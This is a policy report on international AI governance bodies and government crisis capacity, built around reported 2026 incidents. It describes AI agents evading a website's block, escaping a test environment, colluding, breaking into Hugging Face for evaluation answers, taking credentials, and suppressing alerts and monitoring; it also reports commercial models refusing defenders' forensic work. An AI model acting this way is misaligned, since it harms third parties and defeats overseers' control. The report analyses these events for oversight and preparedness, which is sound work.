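# International institutions for AI governance: what they need in a crisis and whether they survive political change

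## What is institutional capacity, and which bodies hold it for AI?

International institutions for AI governance are the public bodies, agreements and regular meetings through which governments try to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence across borders. They include national testing agencies, United Nations panels, summits, treaties and talks between rival powers. Most date from 2023 or later, and many rest on a minister's decision or a joint declaration rather than a law. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These models can now run as agents, programs that carry out long tasks and use other computer systems with little human supervision, so a fault at a company in one country can do damage in another.

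A case from 2026 shows what governments need from these institutions. On 18 June, an agent that the American company OpenAI was testing internally searched for figures on public medicine spending. A statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, and the agent got around the block. In *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened both public and non-public files. Australian systems did not detect the intrusion, and Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reported that the authorities were investigating why. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the company told Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox that researchers use to report software flaws.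 The agency that runs the site alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, five days later. The agent apparently saw no personal records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking of any imagined AI emergency who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom officials should consult, and what legal powers they would need to stop it. Australia did poorly on these questions in June, in the case of an OpenAI agent that hacked its Medicare portal. The developer detected the break-in, 54 days late. Nobody in government was responsible for the problem until ministers set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department, and that taskforce still had to work out how the law treats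 an unintended break-in by software, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and an Office of AI, but Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the country had no federal oversight of AI models.

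### Capacity and crisis

Institutional capacity is the staff, knowledge, legal authority, money and working relationships that let a public body do its job. Each is of little use without the others. To assess a dangerous model, for example, an office needs both the legal right to examine it and staff who can interpret the results. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish capacity from a capability, which is a specific thing a government must be able to do, such as containing a model that has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Every government facing that problem needs the same capability, but each has its own capacity to provide it.

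How much capacity an institution needs therefore depends on its job. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which was a large sum for a public body but less than the major AI companies spend in a week. An evaluator doesn't have to match that spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it does have to compete with those companies for the same engineers.

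Institutional capacity is separate from political will. Albanese had plenty of will in September, when he took his complaint directly to OpenAI's chief executive, but that could not undo the 84-day delay between the break-in and the email. Capacity can also exist without the will to use it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes American government testers who seem to have examined an Anthropic model days before the administration forced it offline. Their findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

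Formal existence is easy to mistake for capacity, because founding documents are public and competence is hard to see. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by people at research institutes in Beijing, grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. For laws, agencies and standards, 51% of the grades reached the level the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". Fourteen countries reached that level for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but only 6 did for reporting incidents and near misses, and only 7 for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The grades are coarse, and governments keep some emergency plans secret, so the true figures for notification and exercises may be higher. Even so, the gap fits the Australian case, where the agencies existed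 but the email went to a general mailbox.

Capacity also differs from good policy. An agency can have the skills and money to enforce a foolish rule, or lack the staff to apply a sensible one. A new government may be right that an agency's policy was mistaken and still need the agency's engineers to carry out the new one. It may also be right that an agency's job was never worth doing. Evidence that cuts have reduced capacity therefore does not by itself show whether the public is worse off.

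Here, a crisis means a sudden event that threatens serious harm and forces decisions before the facts are settled. The Medicare break-in was an incident that fell well short of a crisis, but its facts still took time to settle. Albanese said that three other government websites might be affected, and the premiers of New South Wales and Victoria said that the breach had reached bodies in their states. Marles said that on those three websites the agent had behaved as any member of the public might. Because little was at stake, officials could wait for the investigators. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call only for an alert or shared information, and those that need no international response. The Medicare case would probably fall in the second group, since it did little harm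 but exposed a fault that could recur elsewhere.

A shock also opens a crisis window, a limited time in which governments accept measures they had refused before. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that such windows close as attention shifts and old interests regain influence, and that the most successful responses drew on institutions already in place. If they are right, the capacity that matters is what institutions already have when a shock occurs.

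### Kinds of institution

A national agency belongs to one state and acts under that state's law. It is normally the only kind of institution that can give a company orders, and only if the legislature has granted it that power. The public AI evaluator, a government body that tests frontier models, is a new type of national agency. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since 2026. This report calls it "the US center" throughout. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations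 by May 2026, often on models whose developers had removed or weakened the safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do without them. As Transformer notes, no company has a legal duty to act on the results, and UK AISI has no regulatory powers either.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it, but it does not by itself provide any staff. Member states carry it out through their own agencies and periodic conferences, sometimes with help from a small support office, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty can therefore remain fully in force with few people to check whether states comply.

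An international organisation, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the World Trade Organization, has a secretariat of permanent staff who work for the organisation rather than for any one member. The secretariat keeps records, prepares meetings and knows whom to call in each government, so this knowledge isn't lost when a minister leaves. Member states still provide most of the money and usually keep control of enforcement. The newest such organisation for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

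Governments also meet in informal forums such as the G7 and the G20, which have no founding treaty and normally no permanent staff. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda and does most of the work. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that small clubs can often set policy sooner than wider bodies because their members already agree on much. However, the quality of the work depends on which country takes the presidency next.

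Expert networks link people who do technical work, usually employees of national agencies or universities. They compare methods, run tests together and learn how far to trust each other's measurements. Scientific panels, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assess evidence for governments without telling them what to do. Neither networks nor panels can give orders. Wilkinson and colleagues value expert channels because these can keep working outside the limits of ordinary diplomacy. But a network of government testers loses a member whenever a government disbands its testing team.

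### Binding law and soft law

Binding law creates obligations that a court, a regulator or another state can invoke. Soft law consists of international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and codes of conduct. Most international commitments on AI are soft law. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding" and far from global. By a United Nations count in 2024, only the G7 members had joined all seven leading initiatives, and about a hundred states had joined none.

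Governments can agree on soft law in months, revise it when the technology changes and skip ratification, which in some countries would fail. *International AI Institutions* adds that informal norms can influence behavior and spread while negotiations on a stricter regime are stuck. But if a commitment made in a declaration becomes inconvenient, a government can ignore it without breaking any law.

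Voluntary codes and binding law often work together in practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure for that reason. But companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding, so they have a stronger reason to follow it than to follow a summit declaration. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether either deadline helps in an emergency depends on who receives the report and what they can do in response.

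### The bodies that exist for AI

The table lists the main bodies as of early December 2026. An incident channel is an agreed line that two governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

| Body | Type | Founded | Legal basis | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | National agency | 2023 | Government decision; no regulatory powers | Tests frontier models and advises government |
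| The US center | National agency | 2023 | Executive decision; voluntary agreements with developers | Tests frontier models; main contact for industry |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Expert network | 2024 | Non-binding agreement among members | Joint tests and shared methods |
| AI summit series | Informal forum | 2023 | Soft law (declarations) | Political agreement among leaders and ministers |
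| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Expert panel | 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Assesses evidence on risks and benefits |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum within the UN | 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Discussion among governments |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Informal forum | 2023 | Soft law | Principles and a code of conduct for developers |
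| OECD work on AI | International organisation with a secretariat | 2019 (AI Principles) | Treaty-based organisation; soft-law principles | Common principles and policy data |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty | 2024 | Binding on states that ratify | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | 2024 | Commission decision and the EU AI Act | Supervises general-purpose models |
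| World AI Cooperation Organization | International organisation | 2026 (agreement signed) | Founding agreement among states | Cooperation on beneficial, safe and fair AI |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Bilateral talks | 2026 | Parallel government statements | Exchange of views on risk; incident warnings (planned) |

Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office applies binding rules directly to developers. The US–China channel is the only one intended mainly for warning of incidents, and it is still a plan. Both governments announced it in September in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that before the channel could work, the two sides would need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, an agreed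 threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks one likely trigger is an agent that breaks into a website in the other country, which is roughly what happened to Medicare.

### Four forms of political damage

Politics can reduce an institution's capacity in several ways, of which closure is the easiest to see. A government or a group of members ends the body on a known date, and its staff disperse. How hard this is depends on the body's legal basis. A minister can usually undo what an earlier minister set up, but abolishing a body with its own statute normally requires a vote of the legislature. This is one reason for a bill that would write the US center into law and authorise its funding. A committee of the House of Representatives advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*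 (2026).

An institution is hollowed out when it formally remains in place but loses its staff, money, leadership or freedom to publish. This is harder to date and easier to deny than closure. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

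Dismantling an institution means closing it or weakening it until it can no longer do its job. The second case requires judgement about what the remaining staff can still do. In July, Transformer's sources said the US center was still testing models and doing research, which suggests it had been weakened but not yet dismantled.

When an institution's mission changes, it keeps its staff and budget but uses them for a different purpose. In May 2026 NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, and revised its scope. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* links the change to a White House plan in which the group's purpose was to promote AI development. Yet the new task groups still cover testing, risks, and chemical and biological security. Elected governments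 are entitled to redirect the agencies they run, and a new name is weak evidence of whether capacity has been lost. That depends on whether the same people can still do the earlier work if asked.

Withdrawal is a state's formal exit from a treaty or an international organisation, as when the United States left the WHO. The institution continues for the remaining members, but it loses the departing state's money and some of its access to that state's data and officials. The damage depends on who leaves. An AI body without the United States or China would lack information about most frontier development. Soft-law forums have no exit procedure, so a government can disengage while remaining a listed member, by signing nothing further and sending a junior official, or nobody, to the next meeting.

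## What must be in place before an AI emergency?

Hiring staff, passing laws and building trust with another country all take longer than most emergencies last, so a government has to do them beforehand. Computer security teams follow a standard cycle of preparing, detecting and analysing a problem, containing it, recovering, and reviewing what happened. A government has more to do, and its response has eight functions: detecting the problem, naming the agency in charge, making a technical assessment, notifying other countries, securing the legal power to act, bringing in extra staff, informing the public and reviewing the response.

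The best-documented test of these functions took place in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages that week. The agents took some private data and passwords, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. This was an incident rather than a crisis, like the Medicare break-in a few weeks earlier.

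### Detection and a named owner

Detection requires someone to watch the system and a route for worrying observations to reach a person who can act on them. OpenAI had people watching but lacked such a route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

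Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. The company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

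No government is publicly known to have detected the agents independently. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, which is consistent with the dates the companies gave. A government that depends on company reports will learn of a problem no sooner than the company does, and company monitoring can fail. California's attorney general has pointed to OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

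A named owner is the agency that leads the response and that companies and other officials know to call. Without one, several offices can receive a warning and each assume that another is handling it. It is hard to tell who in Washington owned the Hugging Face incident. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The National Cyber Director's office, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter to federal authorities.

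The FBI had jurisdiction over the break-in as a possible computer crime. But a criminal investigation is meant to identify an offender, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. No federal agency publicly took responsibility for the more urgent question of whether OpenAI could safely keep running the model.

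Britain has a similar gap, though its general emergency planning is more developed. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities. But the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving risk rather than a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs little. American infrastructure policy offers a model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how a designated federal agency for each critical sector brings owners and operators together through standing channels.

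### Technical assessment

Officials assessing an incident need skilled staff, access to the model and its records, and tools that work on malicious material. If they lack any of these, they have to take the company's word for what happened.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the leading commercial models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. A government could do the same, or arrange in advance for its investigators to use commercial models without the usual filters. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but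 only after the break-in.

Access to the model was a harder problem. UK AISI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the less important of the two OpenAI models involved. The main one was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. An evaluator that tests models shortly before release would not normally examine it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to grow, because developers will often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They want governments to receive regular information about unreleased models, as well as reports after an incident.

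### Notification abroad

To warn another government, officials need to know whom to call, how serious an event must be before they report it, and what they may legally share. Mengesha points to two older systems that settle some of this beforehand. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report possible health emergencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents. Rules like these let officials send a warning while the cause is still uncertain, without first negotiating definitions.

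It is not publicly known whether anyone warned a foreign government about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's account of the initial response lists contacts with Hugging Face, security consultants, outside investigators and a software supplier, but no government. Hugging Face has users around the world, so other countries' security agencies would have had good reason to want a warning before the company's public post. If nobody warned them privately, they learned of the attack from that post on 16 July and of its source from OpenAI's announcement five days later.

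Some of the legal groundwork for sharing information exists. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Some American state laws, however, restrict what states can pass on about companies' internal use of AI. The practical methods are also unfinished. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) still lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research topic. The planned US–China incident channel faces the same problems between less friendly governments.

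### Legal power to act

A government needs the legal power to obtain information, or it may never learn that a system is dangerous. It also needs the legal power to stop the system, because otherwise it can only ask the company to act.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", although New York's takes effect only in January 2027. All three laws define the term the same way. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face break-in arguably met the first two conditions but would have had trouble meeting the one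 about catastrophe, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under these laws. Their main objection is that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but developers have no duty to send one unless it does.

A broader reporting duty would take staff time away from fixing the problem. It would also give companies a reason to test less, because they would have to report whatever their tests uncover. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report later, along with minimum testing requirements so that companies cannot avoid reporting by not testing.

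A legal power to stop a system mattered less in July, because OpenAI stopped the work itself. It began halting the tests on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and on 29 July it found and stopped one remaining version. OpenAI describes these as its own measures and mentions no order from any authority. The company acted within days of understanding what was happening, so faster detection would have done more good than a legal power to order a shutdown.

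One company controlled the research model and was willing to switch it off, but that may not be true in the next case. OpenAI expects other models, including openly downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If someone runs such a model on rented computers, the government may have to force cloud providers to cut it off, and it needs a law that lets it do so within hours. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow. California opened its investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in.

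### Extra staff

Few agencies can afford to employ enough specialists for the worst emergency they might face. To borrow the rest, they need contracts already signed, staff in other departments who have agreed to move, and security clearances already granted. Without these arrangements, an agency has to abandon its other work or start recruiting during the emergency.

In July, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers, and Hugging Face hired forensic specialists. A government that started looking for help a week later might have found that the best-qualified firms were already working for the company it wanted to investigate. Arnold and Llerena expect public authorities to need more staff of their own and some help from outside auditors. It is not publicly known whether any American agency added staff to deal with the incident.

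### Public communication

The public needs a source that has checked the facts and has no commercial interest in them. In the first days after OpenAI's announcement, most of what the public knew came from the two companies. Someone also has to decide beforehand who will speak, or several agencies may contradict one another or all keep quiet.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were fairly open. Hugging Face told its users within days to replace their access credentials, and OpenAI published a detailed report five weeks after its first statement. But OpenAI decided what to disclose and when. Its first statement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but not that this was three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. A week later, OpenAI added that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed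 credentials. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that by November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was calling the break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's count and Bonta's may not cover the same kinds of event, and no public body has published its own count to settle the matter.

### Review

A review after an incident requires preserved records, independent investigators, and a right to see the evidence and publish the findings. Without a review, the same fault can cause another incident. OpenAI, for example, agreed to an outside investigation of its models' behavior by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR staff and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published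 on 26 August, they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

This evidence is useful, but OpenAI set its limits. Greenblatt writes that the company defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the first signs in May and the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) took its account of the earlier signs from OpenAI's report, not METR's. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A company can allow all this voluntarily, but no law requires it to. In American aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents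 by law and can demand evidence.

State prosecutors have tried to fill the gap. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California went further and served a subpoena in September. Its complaint says OpenAI replied with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a judge to order changes to those practices and make the company give up any profits from them. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

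OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports, including an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A trial could bring out more evidence than a voluntary review, but a company facing penalties has more reason to keep its engineers quiet. A review meant to find causes therefore works better when it is separate from one meant to assign blame.

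### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

The Hugging Face case shows which functions one incident required, but the next emergency may require others. Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. This works badly for AI because expert forecasts differ enormously. Britain's risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Mengesha and colleagues propose considering a wide range of possible emergencies and identifying capabilities that would help in many of them.

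They begin with four classes of scenario: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-driven cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, which gives eight per class. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the outcome, whether many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The Hugging Face break-in would be an unintended, autonomous attack by a model that few people had access to. If several scenarios fit one combination, they use the most severe. The method is meant to stop planners from choosing only the emergencies they already have in mind. For example, 12 of 15 official American planning scenarios from the 2000s involved terrorism.

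Next they list what a government might need to do. Each capability combines a function with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means stopping the use of a model that is already running. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. Three gates require a yes or no:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time?
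- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and externalities (X) run from 1 (ordinary costs) to 3 (severe, lasting harm to others). Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 (a national emergency), 2 (a global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

To make these judgements, raters go through a scenario from the beginning and stop at the first point where the need exists, a well-meaning government would know of it and want to act, and the action could reach its target. In the Hugging Face case, the need to contain the agents existed by 8 July, but nobody knew whose agents they were until 20 July, when OpenAI was already stopping them. A government with every legal power to shut down the model would therefore have had almost nothing left to do.

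A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Each capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions:

| Rule | Conditions | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Measures that help without serious side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Measures that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Measures that cost only money and effort |
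| Load-bearing | N, E ≥ 2 | Measures with no substitute |
| Worst-case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Measures with no substitute in the most severe scenarios |

Institutional mobilisation (getting the relevant public bodies working together) and joint international action come near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation falls to 0.04, or about one of the study's 28 scenarios, while containing deployment rises to 0.32, or about nine scenarios, the highest score. This suggests that coordination helps in most emergencies but rarely settles one, and that the ability to cut off a model is needed less often but can end the crisis. If the result holds, a government could invest in coordination before deciding how much risk it is willing to accept.

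The study also suggests that governments can't improvise much of the response. Loss-of-control scenarios called for a capability that a competent government could not produce in time in 62% of cases, and concentration-of-power scenarios did so in 57%, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments already have laboratories, health agencies and cyber defence teams that can help with the last two. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were indispensable, so a government with ten of them might do little better than one with none.

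These numbers illustrate a method and are not a sound basis for a budget. The team listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. The worst-case rule uses only seven scenarios. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but it makes the answer depend partly on which scenarios were chosen. The method covers what a generally competent government would need, without assessing what any actual government has, and it leaves open when to start funding a capability. The ranking of coordination is more believable than the exact scores because it changes little from rule to rule, although all the rules use the same few ratings.

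### Response plans for loss of control

Other researchers have gone deeper into single kinds of emergency. Gruetzemacher's review of this work shows how two of the main groups differ, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's two response plans from 2025 concentrate on which organisations must be ready and how they would coordinate. A third RAND study examines drastic technical options for use against an AI system that is out of control everywhere, including shutting down the internet and using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics. The British centre pays more attention to recognising the danger. It treats loss of control as a situation in which an AI has the wrong goals, resists correction and has enough power to matter. It has also looked for gaps in the UK government's arrangements.

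The two approaches complement each other. RAND's plans are more useful to an official deciding whom to involve, and the British work is more useful to one deciding whether the emergency is a loss of control at all. Mengesha and colleagues object that such plans cover one class of threat in depth and neglect the others. That criticism is fair if a government relies on one plan alone, but the plans also provide detail that a broad list of capabilities lacks.

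Gruetzemacher's plan has two steps. Responders first contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. They then neutralise the threat before restoring service, because otherwise it would return when service does. OpenAI's response on 5 July illustrates this risk on a small scale. The company repaired the system and resumed testing without dealing with the agents' behavior, and three days later the agents escaped again.

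The right way to contain an AI emergency depends on its cause. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Governments and companies can install these now with little political difficulty. An AI that deliberately resists control would adapt to a fixed cut-off, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down power grids. The harshest measures could themselves kill many people, so he wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power first, partly so that leaders would be willing to order a shutdown if necessary.

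Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection out of his plan and argues that the response should work even when detection is poor. July's events count against this for smaller incidents, since neither company could stop the agents at their source until it knew where they came from. His plan is for catastrophes, which would be harder to miss, but a catastrophe may well start as a small incident.

Separate plans also have to fit together. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would state what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that action and what resources they would commit. A public authority could then find gaps in the plans before an emergency. Companies might resist because a written trigger would limit their freedom and show rivals and regulators what they would give up. He suggests rewarding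 good plans with access to government contracts, and making companies forfeit a deposit if they fail to act when their trigger is met.

Such a registry would need permanent staff to test the plans in exercises and revise them. Otherwise, governments may keep relying on outdated plans. Mengesha and colleagues point out that American planning scenarios from the 2000s were still shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

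## Did institutions built in advance make the difference in past crises?

Permanent staff, exercises and draft agreements cost money every year, and the emergencies that would justify them may never come. The case for paying for them anyway rests mostly on history. Institutions that already exist when a crisis begins can limit the harm during it and help governments agree on better rules afterwards, though an institution may do one of these well and the other badly.

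### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government did not promptly warn its neighbours. Five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, when an accident could send radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a state can ask for foreign experts and equipment, who directs them, and who bears the costs and legal claims. The first took effect in October 1986 and the second in February 1987.

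Governments had been discussing such rules for more than two decades. The IAEA's plan for sending help after accidents dated from 1959, and in 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with four Nordic countries. It circulated model agreements for other countries in 1967 (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). But governments abandoned the first attempt at a general treaty, a draft on emergency assistance in the 1960s, as unattainable, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention. Other members expected the negotiations to take too long, so the IAEA first wrote advisory guidelines, partly for negotiators to use later. It issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents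 in 1985.

Chernobyl ended the delay, and the IAEA's governing board called for negotiations on 21 May 1986. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reproduces the texts and the experts' closing statements. The Australian expert called the drafts that IAEA staff had prepared for the meeting "invaluable".

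The treaties clearly drew on the guidelines. The preamble to the assistance convention mentions the IAEA's guidelines on the subject, and the IAEA later published both sets of guidelines alongside the working drafts in a volume of negotiating documents. The link is less certain for the notification convention, whose preamble mentions only existing agreements between countries. In both treaties, the negotiators turned recommendations into legal duties and gave the IAEA a permanent role in passing on warnings and requests for help.

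The guidelines had not settled the hardest question, whether the duty to warn should cover nuclear weapons. India and six other countries wanted it to cover every accident that could harm another state. Some nuclear-armed states refused, and the experts compromised on an article that lets states report weapons accidents if they choose. India's expert complained that the treaty would let some countries "get away with what they wanted", but did not block it. The Dutch expert pointed out another weakness, that the country where an accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to matter abroad. He would have preferred a more objective test covering any accident that set off an extensive emergency response outside the plant.

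Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls the treaties a considerable achievement but thinks they reflect governments' determination to keep control of nuclear matters at home. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensating western Europe, where governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

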